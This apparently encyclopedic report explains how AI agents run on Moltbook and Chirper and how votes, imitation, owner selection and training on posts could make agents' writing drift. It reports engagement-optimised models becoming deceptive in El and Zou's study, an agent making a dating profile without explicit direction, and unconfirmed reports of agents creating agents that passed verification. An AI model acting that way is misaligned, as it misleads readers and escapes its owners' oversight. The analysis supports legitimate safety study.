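# Social platforms run by AI agents, and the feedback loops that engagement can create among them

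## What agent platforms are and how they run

An agent platform is a social site where most of the posts, replies and votes come from AI agents. An agent here is a program, built on a language model, that takes actions such as posting without a person approving each one. Its owner, the person who sets it up, writes its instructions and can direct or stop it. The largest agent platform is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026 and Meta bought in March. People can read Moltbook, but its rules allow only agents to post, reply and vote.

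These sites contain all the parts of a feedback loop. Agents write posts, and other agents vote on them and reply. The agents that wrote the posts can see those votes and replies (engagement signals) before they write again. If the signals change what they write next, the content of the whole site can drift in a direction that neither the agents' owners nor anyone at the company chose. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what an agent reads before it writes, what it keeps from one visit to the next, and which numbers the site shows it.

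Feeds of AI-made video are a different case, because there people order the clips and people's viewing decides which of them spread.

### Agents and scripted bots

A language model on its own only produces text. Cohney (2026), in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, explains that it becomes an agent when a computer runs the commands it writes and pastes each result back into its input before it writes again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another command. A command might edit a document, send an email, fetch a page of forum posts, or submit a post, so an assistant meant for office chores can join a forum without any special software.

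Bots had been posting on social networks for years before this. A scripted bot follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as "repost anything with this hashtag". *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), a study of bots that run on language models, reports that scripted bots needed complex rules and strictly assigned roles, while a short written description is enough to start a language-model bot, which then adjusts its behaviour as it goes.

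The difference matters a lot for feedback loops. A scripted bot that receives a thousand upvotes does the same thing the next day, unless its programmer wrote a rule about upvotes. An agent receives the vote count as text in its input, and any text in the input can affect what the model writes next. The agent can therefore respond to votes without being programmed to, but nobody can look up in the code what the response will be.

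### One cycle of an OpenClaw agent

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. An owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and talks to it through a messaging app. It is mainly a personal assistant for tasks such as handling email and calendars. To join Moltbook, the owner shares a sign-up link and the agent registers itself, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The owner then posts on X to link the account to a person.

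From then on, a timer triggers the visits. OpenClaw's documentation calls it the heartbeat. It fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, and the owner can change the interval, confine it to certain hours or switch it off. Each time, the software sends the model a standard prompt to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md if one exists, follow it strictly, and answer with a fixed code if nothing needs attention.

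The file is a short checklist. The documentation's examples are everyday tasks, such as scanning the inboxes for anything urgent and looking ahead in the calendar. Adding a line about checking Moltbook makes the forum part of the same round. If the file is blank, the software skips the run to save money, but if there is no file, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

Without a timer like the heartbeat, an assistant would mostly act when its owner wrote to it. Agents left alone post at regular intervals, and a message from the owner disrupts that rhythm. Li (2026), a management researcher at Tsinghua University, used this difference to distinguish undirected posts from prompted ones.

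Once activated, the model works from its context, which is all the text it reads before it writes. The context includes the owner's standing instructions and can include saved notes from earlier sessions. OpenClaw keeps the standing instructions in a file called SOUL.md, which Cohney compares to an ordinary prompt with a few lines about how the agent should behave. For example, an owner who thinks it would be funny for the agent to found a religion can write that instruction in the file.

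How much conversation history an agent carries into each heartbeat depends on one setting. By default, the heartbeat runs inside the agent's main session and includes the full history, which OpenClaw puts at around 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That history may still contain the agent's last post and the replies it fetched an hour ago. The owner can choose to start a fresh session for each heartbeat, which cuts the input to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens and costs far less. The agent then has only what it wrote down and what it fetches again. Two agents with identical instructions can therefore differ sharply in how much information they have about the response to their earlier posts when they write the next one.

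To visit the site, the agent sends a request to Moltbook's programming interface, the set of addresses through which programs use the site, and gets back a list of posts. It can then write a new post, reply to a post or comment, vote up or down, follow another agent, or do nothing. Each action is a command that returns a result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. Since February 2026, Moltbook has also responded to submissions with an arithmetic puzzle embedded in garbled text about lobsters, which a language model can decode faster than a person can.

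Before it goes idle, the agent may save new notes, such as an agent it wants to answer or a topic that got a good response. It can also change its checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, which is an ordinary file. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent will rewrite the file if asked, and an owner can add a standing instruction to improve the list whenever it becomes outdated. Something the agent reads on one visit can then shape the instructions it follows on the next. Other owners never change the file, and their agents follow the same list every time.

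Each heartbeat is a full run of the model, which the owner pays for, so the documentation suggests using a cheaper model for heartbeats. An agent may therefore post on Moltbook using a different model from the one its owner talks to during the day.

### Submolts, karma and the feed

Moltbook sorts its posts into submolts, topic communities like Reddit's subreddits, with names such as m/gaming. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 33,324 of them in a crawl of the site's first eight months. That count overstates the site's variety, though. Every new agent joins the same five communities by default, including m/general and m/introductions. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, filtered spam out of the posts from the first three weeks and found that m/general alone held 66% of the rest.

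Votes on a post produce its score. An agent's karma is the running total of the approval it has received from others across posts. The feed can rank posts by score, so votes help decide what other agents read, or it can list the newest posts first. The homepage has also shown a leaderboard based on karma.

An agent can see nearly all of this through the public interface. Chen and colleagues used it to download each post's upvotes, downvotes, comment count, time and submolt, and De Marzo and colleagues also worked with authors' karma and follower numbers. Agents use the site through the same kind of interface, so they can look up how their own posts did, read the replies, and check how everyone else's posts did.

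Whether an agent checks the votes on its posts depends on the commands it runs. An agent that fetches the newest posts, answers two of them and goes idle may never learn how its last post was received. The OpenClaw heartbeat itself includes no instruction to check votes.

Downvotes make up only 0.31% of the about 13.5 million votes in the data of De Marzo and colleagues, so a post's score is in practice a count of its upvotes, and an agent learns very little from the site about what others dislike. Most authors also get little positive feedback. The votes are spread over 4.16 million posts, an average of a little over three per post, and the typical post gets fewer because a small share of posts receives a large share of the votes. About 56% of posts have no comments, so an agent that checked its last post would often find a few upvotes and no comments.

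### From Chirper.ai to Moltbook and Meta

Chirper.ai, a predecessor of Moltbook, opened in April 2023. The site resembles X but has only agents as users, and it had more than 45,000 accounts when *Are you in a Masquerade?* described it that summer. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, later compared over 65,000 agents and 7.7 million posts from the site with a sample of over 117,000 accounts and 16 million posts from Mastodon, a network of human users.

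A person creates an agent on Chirper by writing a short description of a character. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), the platform wraps this description in a hidden prompt that tells the agent to act on its own, pursue its own goals and treat the site as a place to build relationships. The agents ran on ChatGPT in 2023 and mainly on Claude 3.7 during the period the later study covers.

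Chirper deliberately limits its agents' memory. It stores short text summaries that let an agent recall whether its earlier encounters with another were broadly good or bad, but not the full exchanges. At each step, the platform asks the agent to choose from a menu of actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) lists the options, which include posting, replying, liking or disliking, following, searching the web and viewing recent trending posts. An agent could therefore see what was popular before it wrote, three years before Moltbook made the idea famous.

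One company runs all of Chirper's agents with the same tools and, for long stretches, largely the same model, so differences between agents come mostly from their descriptions and what has happened to them since. Moltbook's agents run on their owners' machines, with different models, notes and habits of supervision. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents also serve as personal assistants and coding tools, and that the forum is a side activity. This makes Moltbook harder to study than Chirper, but also more consequential, because an agent that reads strangers' posts there may have access to somebody's email.

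Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026, a day after the earliest activity in the researchers' data. Schlicht has said that he wrote none of its code and directed an AI assistant to build it. Mediafax's *Moltbook*, citing NBC News, reports that by his account more than 37,000 agents used the site and over a million people came to watch in less than a week. By then he had also handed most of the site's operation to his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, which welcomed newcomers, made announcements, deleted spam and banned accounts.

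Meta confirmed the purchase on March 10, 2026, but did not disclose the price. TechRadar reports that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. A Meta spokesperson said the move would open new ways for agents to work for people and businesses. Meta has kept the site running since, and at the start of October it was still receiving roughly 10,000 new posts a day.

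Agents also appear on other kinds of sites. On MoltMatch, an experimental dating platform that drew press attention in February 2026, they create profiles and screen matches for their owners. Jack Luo, a student, found that his OpenClaw agent had made him a profile there without his explicit direction. Agents on MoltMatch deal with each other on people's behalf, and the site is not centred on a shared feed of posts. Moltbook and Chirper remain the two platforms on which researchers have counted agents' posts in the millions.

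### How large Moltbook is

Almost any figure for Moltbook's size is defensible, depending on what one counts.

| Count | Figure | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 2,895,874 | June 6, 2026 | Moltbook's own counter |
| "Human-verified" agents | 206,839 | June 6, 2026 | Moltbook's own counter |
| Agents that posted or commented at least once | 184,909 | January 27 to October 6, 2026 | De Marzo and colleagues |
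| Agents active in the busiest week | about 124,000 | launch period | De Marzo and colleagues |

The widely reported total of 2.9 million accounts is close to useless as a measure of activity, since only about 6% of those agents ever wrote anything. De Marzo and colleagues give 12%, but they divide by an older total of 1.5 million accounts, which the security firm Wiz traced to only about 17,000 owners. Their count of active agents also omits those that only read and vote.

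The number of agents active each week has also fallen by more than a factor of ten, from a peak near 124,000 to below 12,400. Only a few tens of agents a day now post or comment for the first time. Posting has held up much better, at about 10,000 posts a day, so the remaining agents must each write at least five or six posts a week on average. Moltbook in October 2026 has a fairly small population of steady posters, whereas studies from its first fortnight describe a much more crowded platform.

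Those early studies recorded the decline in engagement as it happened. Chen and colleagues found that the mean number of comments per post dropped from 31.7 in the first eleven days to 8.3 in the next three days and then to 1.7 in the week ending February 16. The means exaggerate the fall because a few early threads had enormous comment counts, including one with more than 112,000. But the typical post's count still fell. The study's ratios of mean to median imply that it was about four in each of the first two periods and zero in the third. The researchers could retrieve only 236,104 posts at a time when Moltbook claimed more than 1.5 million on its homepage.

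The eight-month crawl is the better source for totals. It collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The post count is probably a little low, since the crawler caught only about 85% of new posts from June onward. The comment count needs a much bigger correction because bots flooded 33,578 posts with repetitive replies. Those posts are under 1% of the total but hold around 10 million comments, about half of all comments collected. Excluding those posts, Moltbook averages a little over two comments per post.

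## How votes and replies can change what agents write

Votes and replies can change what agents write in four ways. An agent can check how its own posts did and write more like the ones that did well. It can also copy posts that rank high in the feed, without checking its own. Owners can keep the agents that earn the most karma and switch off the others. And developers can train models on posts from the site, so that the models come to write like the successful posts. These routes differ a lot in how fast they work, what they require and who would be likely to notice them.

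### Agents that read their own scores

Suppose an agent writes two posts. One explains how it fixed a calendar that would not sync, and it gets one upvote. The other is a gloomy post about losing its memory between sessions, and it gets forty. At the next heartbeat, the agent fetches both posts with their scores, and the model writes a third post with that record in its context. The record alone can make the model more likely to write another gloomy post.

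Language models can learn from scores in this way, as Song, Moeini and colleagues showed in *Reward Is Enough* (2025). They gave a model a task, scored its answer with a number, and asked again with all the earlier answers and scores in the prompt. The answers improved as the record grew, without any retraining. They improved even when the same model did the scoring, which is close to what happens on a site where language models cast the votes. But the researchers designed their prompts to produce improvement, and they supplied every score in every round. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) formally assumes the same tendency, that a model's expected score is higher when its context holds high-scoring examples than when it holds low-scoring ones. An agent on Moltbook has to fetch such examples before they can affect what it writes.

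In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each one about every 20 minutes. They published the checklist that all thirteen followed. Each agent had to check its notifications, answer comments on its posts, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three, upvote and follow what it liked, post if it had something to say, and save the time of the visit. The checklist doesn't include checking the vote counts on earlier posts. Agents that follow it get plenty of information from replies but little from votes, though an owner could change that by adding one line to the checklist.

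*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Moltbook's first twelve days, the median post got its first comment after 34 seconds. An agent can therefore respond to a post's reception at its next heartbeat, half an hour later on OpenClaw's default setting, if it has the scores or replies in its context, or a saved note about them. When a session fills up, at 200,000 tokens for some of the models that Wilson and colleagues used, OpenClaw condenses the older material into a summary. The summary may keep a note such as "Posts about memory loss do well" but drop the two scores that prompted it.

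An agent may also learn the wrong lesson from its votes. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports a mean of 2.4 upvotes across roughly 1.3 million Moltbook posts, 53.9% of which received none. Suppose one style earns 10% more than that mean, or 2.64 upvotes per post. Even if votes varied no more than random arrivals at a steady rate, an agent would need about 350 posts in each style before the difference reached two standard errors. At five or six posts a week, those 700 posts would take more than two years. Real votes vary much more, so an agent that adapts to its own scores is mostly reacting to luck.

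An owner who reads the agent's notes has a good chance of noticing that votes or replies have changed what it writes, because the lesson is written there in plain English. If the agent works from scores in its session history and saves no notes, the owner would have to compare its posts over time to see the change.

### Agents that copy what ranks high

Votes can influence even an agent that keeps no notes and starts a fresh session at every heartbeat. Suppose it fetches the 25 top posts, twelve of which open with a confession of some embarrassing failure, and then writes a confession of its own. The agent has never seen its own score and will have no record of this post tomorrow, but other agents' votes shaped what it wrote by putting the confessions at the top.

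The effect of votes depends largely on how the agent sorts the feed. The agents in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues asked for the newest posts. In a newest-first feed, a style that makes up 5% of posts also makes up about 5% of what agents read, so imitation doesn't change its share on average. A feed ranked by score shows agents more of the posts that have won votes. An agent can switch between the two by changing one word in its request.

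Imitation can work within a single heartbeat, and it needs no memory, so limits on memory like Chirper's do not prevent it.

If votes and replies make agents' posts more alike, an owner who checks only their agent's latest post will find it very hard to notice, because that post will look ordinary. Only somebody who follows the whole site for weeks, such as a researcher or Meta, could see the change, and they would still have to rule out other causes.

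Brach and colleagues describe a loop in which agreeable posts rise in the rankings, attract upvotes and push agents further towards seeking approval. But they did not measure whether any agent changed. Their evidence is the tone of the site, where a classifier rated 66.6% of posts neutral, 19.5% positive and 13.9% negative. Developers train models to be agreeable, so a site full of agents would probably have that tone even without votes. The tone also barely differed between communities, which led the researchers to conclude that the social environment was too thin to override the models' training.

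### Owners who keep the winners

An agent that ignores every vote can still be part of a feedback loop if its owner pays attention to karma. An owner might run 88 agents, each with a slightly different SOUL.md file. At the end of the week, the owner sorts them by karma, copies the files of the top ten with small changes, and switches off the other 78. After a few rounds of this selective breeding, the surviving agents would share whatever traits helped their predecessors collect karma, even if no agent ever adapted its own behavior.

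Wiz counted an average of 88 registered accounts per owner, a figure that De Marzo and colleagues repeat. Few accounts ever posted, so the average shows that owners could run such a contest, but not how many do. The karma leaderboard that Chen and colleagues documented on Moltbook's homepage gives owners a reason to care.

Copying an agent's SOUL.md file would carry over much of what makes the agent distinctive. Wilson and colleagues varied the SOUL.md file, the underlying model, and the rules on autonomy and memory, and found that SOUL.md had the largest effect on how the agents wrote. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and one told to explain things averaged 261.

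The speed of this route depends on how often the owner reviews the agents, which might be weekly, or daily if a script does it. The owner knows they are selecting for karma but may not know which trait is earning it. A successful file might produce a warmer tone, or it might produce more boasting about things the agent never did. Karma is also a running total, which favours agents that post often. An agent that posts ten times a day and gets two upvotes each time beats one that posts once a day and gets fifteen. Outsiders can see only that some accounts go quiet and new ones appear.

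Agents may be able to add new agents to Moltbook without a person. Wilson and colleagues mention online reports of agents that created other agents and got them through the site's account verification, but did not confirm those reports.

### How fast a style could spread

A small model shows how these processes could change a whole site. It is an illustration and does not estimate anything about Moltbook.

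Suppose a style appears in a share *p* of all posts, and each post in that style earns 10% more engagement than other posts. In every cycle, each agent picks a style to copy with a probability proportional to the engagement that the style received. The style's share in the next cycle is then

1.1*p* / (1.1*p* + 1 − *p*).

If the style starts at 5 of every 100 posts, those posts get 5.5 units of engagement and the other 95 get 95. The style's new share is 5.5/100.5, or about 5.5%. This small increase compounds because the odds of the style, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a factor of exactly 1.1 in every cycle.

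When 5% of posts use the style, the odds that a post uses it are 1 to 19. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, so they have to grow 19-fold. At 10% growth per cycle, this takes ln 19 / ln 1.1 = 2.944 / 0.0953, or about 31 cycles. With one cycle every half hour, the style goes from 5% to half of all posts in about 15 hours.

| Cycles | Time at one cycle per half hour | Odds | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
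| 0 | 0 hours | 0.053 | 5% |
| 10 | 5 hours | 0.137 | 12% |
| 20 | 10 hours | 0.354 | 26% |
| 31 | 15.5 hours | 1.01 | 50% |
| 62 | 31 hours | 19.4 | 95% |

That speed assumes that every agent responds in every cycle. If only one agent in twenty responds, chosen afresh each cycle, and the rest write as before, each step is a twentieth as large. The share then takes about 600 cycles, or a little over 12 days, to reach 50%. If no agent responds, the share stays at 5% however many votes the style gets.

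The same arithmetic applies if owners copy their agents in proportion to karma. With one review a week, 31 cycles take about seven months. Keeping only the top ten is a stricter rule and would work faster.

Detecting the 10% advantage could take an individual agent years, but the style can spread without any agent detecting it. Each agent's choice of what to copy can be mostly noise, but over thousands of agents the noise largely cancels out and the small advantage remains.

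The process needs no central controller. One agent writes a post, a second upvotes it, a formula sorts the feed, and a third agent writes something similar. None of the agents needs a view about where the site is heading. Natural selection works the same way, through variation, unequal success and copying. The company chooses the ranking formula, which affects how large an advantage popular styles get. But it can choose a formula for ordinary commercial reasons and still end up with a drift in what agents write that nobody at the company wanted or predicted.

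### What slows a loop down

The model leaves out several things that weaken or stop such a loop on a real site, and the most important may be an agent's standing instructions. An agent rereads SOUL.md every session, which pulls it back towards the same starting point. Even a fairly weak pull is enough to contain the style's 10% advantage in the model. If one post in ten follows the original instructions, under which agents use the style 5% of the time, and the other nine copy in proportion to engagement, the style levels off at about 18% of posts and never reaches half. If two posts in ten follow the instructions, it levels off at about 8%.

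*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found strong inertia of this kind in Moltbook's early posts and attributes how an agent develops mainly to its underlying model or its initial prompt. But this inertia protects agents only while their instructions stay the same. Wilson and colleagues denied their agents permission to edit SOUL.md because an agent's personality had drifted in an earlier case. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md encourages agents to update their files as a form of memory, with a request to tell the owner if they change SOUL.md itself.

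Agents without memory can't learn from their own scores unless they look the scores up again. The wider effects of memory are less clear. Wilson and colleagues compared agents with and without memory at two levels of autonomy. Among the cautious agents, the one without memory posted in eleven communities and the one with memory in four, which the researchers took to suggest that memory makes agents settle into habits. But among the freer agents, the one with memory posted in more communities, eight compared with five. Each condition had only one agent, so neither result is strong evidence.

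Attention to a post also fades, so each post has only a short time to influence others. De Marzo and colleagues found that the proportional growth of a post's comment count is roughly inversely proportional to the post's age, so at ten hours it is about a tenth of what it was at one hour or less. A style can still persist if new posts in that style keep replacing the old ones. The site would be protected if agents got bored of confessions and upvoted them less once the feed was full of them, because the 10% advantage would then shrink as the style spread. The model holds that advantage constant, which is probably its least realistic assumption.

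### Scores and quality

Votes reflect a post's quality only in part, so a process that selects for high scores rewards anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves the post. If votes measured quality perfectly, agents that chased votes would write better posts.

In a simple model, a post's score is the sum of its quality and some other appeal, such as flattery or a dramatic opening. If the two are independent and vary equally, picking the posts with the highest scores raises both by the same amount on average, so half of the improvement in the score is real improvement in the posts. But better quality might require an agent to run a test or check a source, while a dramatic opening takes one sentence. Once agents or their owners start working towards the score, most of the gain is likely to come from whichever part is easier to produce. The result can be worse than no selection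 at all if the easier part displaces quality, for example when an invented story outscores an accurate report.

*Form Without Function* argues that votes on Moltbook do not reflect the quality of content, citing the lack of downvotes and the many posts with no votes. This evidence mostly shows how little agents vote, not whether the posts with votes are better than the rest. To find that out, a person would have to judge a sample of posts without seeing their scores. Votes on comments give agents even less information, since 97.3% of comments got no upvotes.

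### Training on the platform's posts

The three routes so far change only an agent's context or instructions. Training changes the weights of the model behind the agent, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text, so a new SOUL.md or a wiped memory does not undo the change.

Votes can change what agents write fairly quickly through fine-tuning, a further round of training on an existing model. An owner with some technical skill could collect the site's most upvoted posts and fine-tune a freely available model on them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a similar method with a simulated audience: the model wrote two versions of a post, twenty artificial readers chose between them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winners. Models can also change more slowly, without anyone aiming for engagement, when a developer collects text from the web to train its next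 model and that text includes posts from agent platforms. This could take many months to have any effect, and no one would then be able to trace a habit of the new model to particular posts. The developer would have the best chance of noticing a change, by testing the model before and after training.

Votes can influence this process because they help decide which text gets seen and reused. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if people pick the outputs they like and a developer keeps retraining the model on those picks, the model ends up maximising whatever people were selecting for. This is much like the copying model, except that the weights change as well as the posts. On an agent platform, though, other models do most of the picking, and their preferences may change when developers retrain them. *Self-Consuming Generative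 Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a similar problem in people, where a model's outputs change the preferences that guide the next round of picking. It also cites work on several models that learn from each other's output, where the effect of the picking can grow, shrink or reverse.

Training models on text written by other models can make them worse, even when votes play no part. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes this effect, which it calls model collapse, in models that each learn from text the previous generation wrote. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the output narrows until it has little in common with the original text.

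Much of the cause is sampling. If one post in a thousand covers some unusual topic, and the next model trains on a random thousand posts, there is a 37% chance that none of them covers it. A model that only reproduces what it has seen will then never write about the topic, and neither will its successors. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its predecessor's output, performance fell, but only slightly if they kept 10% of the original human-written text in every round.

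Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that older text stays on the web when models add new text. They trained a series of small language models on short stories, with each model writing stories to train the next. Errors on test stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The models still got worse when trained on a growing set of only model-written stories, so the benefit did not come just from having more text.

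The researchers also explain the difference mathematically for a simpler kind of model. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the error added in round *i* is proportional to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds follow. In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the result shows the value of keeping a fixed body of good text, whoever wrote it.

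Other researchers are less reassured. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites arguments that accumulation only delays the damage and that each round may need fresh human data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of model-written text can halt a model's progress. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "collapse" refers to several different failures. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing, while the 0.1% result is about whether extra data stops helping, and a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

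There is much more agreement on the practical advice. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends always keeping some human text, with model-written text at 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that training remains stable when the ratio of human to model-written data is above a threshold. Training on text from many different models seems to help less. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, found that text from several sources slowed the damage modestly when all the training text was model-written, but the benefit disappeared when half of it was human. The variety of models on Moltbook is therefore a weak safeguard.

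Brach and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, at three strengths, and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. At the highest strength, accuracy fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Fine-tuning on the same number of Reddit posts had a similar effect, lowering accuracy to about 21% at every strength. At the lowest strength, the Reddit posts lowered accuracy slightly more than the Moltbook posts did.

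A second test, in which another model rated the answers for harmful intent, gave similar results. The original model scored 93 out of 100, the Moltbook versions between 80 and 92.5, and the Reddit versions between 75 and 92.5, with wide margins of error. Social media posts in general seem to be poor training material for this model. However, the experiment does not test a feedback loop, because the researchers trained the model only once and did not select posts by their votes.

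When developers train a model from scratch, the amount of text from agents matters too. The posts from Moltbook's first twelve days contain about 23 million words. Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Even a hundred times as much Moltbook text would make up less than 0.02% of a training set that size. Links could raise the share somewhat, because crawlers follow them and Moltbook's posts link to moltbook.com more often than to any other site. But agents' posts would probably have little effect on a large model unless its developer sought them out or gave them extra weight.

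## Four views of the danger

Votes could change what agents write without doing any harm. People who worry about agent platforms tend to assert several things at once, and their critics often answer only one of them. Spelled out, the argument for alarm makes five claims:

1. Autonomy: agents write posts without a person directing each one.
2. Adaptation: upvotes, replies and other engagement signals change what agents write next.
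3. Distortion: those changes favour false or harmful posts over accurate and harmless ones.
4. Amplification: the platform shows the false or harmful posts to far more readers than it shows others.
5. Harm: people or other computer systems end up worse off.

Somebody who gives each of the five claims a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together about a 17% chance. The overall chance of harm is higher, because some kinds of harm don't require all five to be true. For example, a person who writes a scam by hand and has an agent post it can cause harm without any autonomy or adaptation by the agent.

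### The first week's reactions

The loudest early alarm about Moltbook concerned how capable and independent AI was becoming, and had little to do with engagement. On January 30, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder who later directed AI at Tesla, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, according to Axios' *No humans needed* (2026). A takeoff here is a period when AI improves so fast that people lose track of it. In a longer quotation in *Welcome to Moltbook*, he described the agents as "self-organizing" and noted that they were discussing how to speak privately. Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of the singularity", which Fortune (2026) explains as the point when AI could surpass human intelligence. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, took the site as a sign that AI systems can set and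 pursue their own goals. Its article *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment* also asked what would happen if they could copy themselves to other computers.

These fears are about what agents want. A feedback loop can form without agents wanting anything, so evidence that nobody on Moltbook was plotting does little to show whether votes are changing the posts.

Karpathy partly retreated in a post that Fortune dates to late the same Friday, calling Moltbook "a dumpster fire right now" and a "computer security nightmare at scale". He also advised people not to run the software on their own computers and, as Futurism reports, conceded that he might have been "overhyping" the site. The screenshots he had first quoted turned out to be fake, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. But he still thought that networks like this could reach millions of bots and that their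 second-order effects were hard to predict.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar distinction at the Cisco AI Summit in early February, saying that Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not.

Others replied to the alarm that the agents were only playing a role. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests in *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* (2026) that it is more useful to ask whether a post has real causes and real effects. In his example, an agent complains about having to work on a cryptocurrency site, and a reader can ask whether it really has that job without settling whether it can be annoyed. The equivalent test for a feedback loop is whether earlier votes helped cause the post and whether the post changed what anyone did next, and an agent that is only playing a role can pass both parts.

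### Competition that corrupts by accident

El and Zou start from the economics of market failure. A company that tunes a model to sell more, or an influencer who tunes one to win engagement, keeps the gains. The harm from a misleading pitch or an invented detail in a news post falls mostly on the public, and the company pays only if somebody holds it legally liable. Firms therefore have stronger reasons to optimise for the audience than to look for side effects. A firm that holds back risks losing customers to one that doesn't. El and Zou call the result Moloch's Bargain, after a 2014 essay by Alexander about competition.

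On this view, models can learn to deceive without anyone asking them to. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful and trained them on whatever a simulated audience preferred. Dishonest or harmful content became more common on nearly every measure, although one of the two models included less disinformation in its social media posts after training.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon have to deal with one another. An agent that passes every test by itself can still contribute to serious harm as part of a network. The survey has 44 authors from universities, AI companies and research groups, and the Cooperative AI Foundation published it a year before Moltbook opened.

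Two of the survey's seven risk factors bear directly on engagement. The authors call them selection pressures and destabilising dynamics.

Selection pressures determine which behaviours survive. Training is the strongest today, but users and developers also keep the agents that perform well and replace the rest. Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection from competition, which can be intense even among agents that cannot change.

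Destabilising dynamics arise when systems keep reacting to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed for $24 million. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. Both examples show that mutual reaction can produce a result nobody chose. They only loosely resemble a forum, though, because a post doesn't trigger a sale and an agent can ignore what it reads.

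Hammond and colleagues also ran a small experiment on how errors build up. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or as humour, and after each rewrite they tested whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This happened without any votes or competition, so agents could spread errors even if engagement didn't influence what they wrote. But a wrong answer may only mean that a rewrite left out a detail, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models that agents run on now.

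The survey includes a result that suggests selection does not always corrupt agents. Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a repeated game in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. Later generations inherited the strategies that had worked. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, while GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. The same kind of selection can therefore affect models differently, and Moltbook has a mixture of them.

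This view assumes adaptation and distortion but not autonomy, since in El and Zou's setting a company or campaign deliberately trains the model and only the side effects are unintended. Its proponents still have to show who or what does the optimising on Moltbook. The site doesn't retrain anyone's model, so the pressure would have to come from scores that agents read, popular posts that they copy, or owners who keep the most successful agents.

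### Agents that ignore each other and people who pull the strings

Sceptics make two separate arguments, one about people and one about agents.

One view is that people were behind the Moltbook posts that caused the excitement. Heaven (2026), in *Moltbook was peak AI theater*, an article for MIT Technology Review, treats the site as a better guide to the current mania for AI than to the future of agents. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes a passage from that article that calls even the posts bots wrote "more puppetry than autonomy". In the same passage, Cobus Greyling, who works at the agent developer Kore.ai, says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 dismisses everything about Moltbook as hype, partly because one person can register many agents and people can pose as agents to post.

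Greyling is right that the setup needs a person, but his claim is too strong as a description of each post. Once the heartbeat is running, an agent can reply to something its owner has never read. The site also provides some of the direction. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reproduces the sign-up file, which has agents add a line to their checklist to fetch a page of instructions from moltbook.com every four hours or more and follow it.

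In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) takes a more careful position than the journalists. He concludes that the viral stories about machine consciousness, religion and hostility to humanity were "overwhelmingly human-driven", and that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. But he warns against treating the whole site as a fabrication, because tens of thousands of agents were reading and answering one another.

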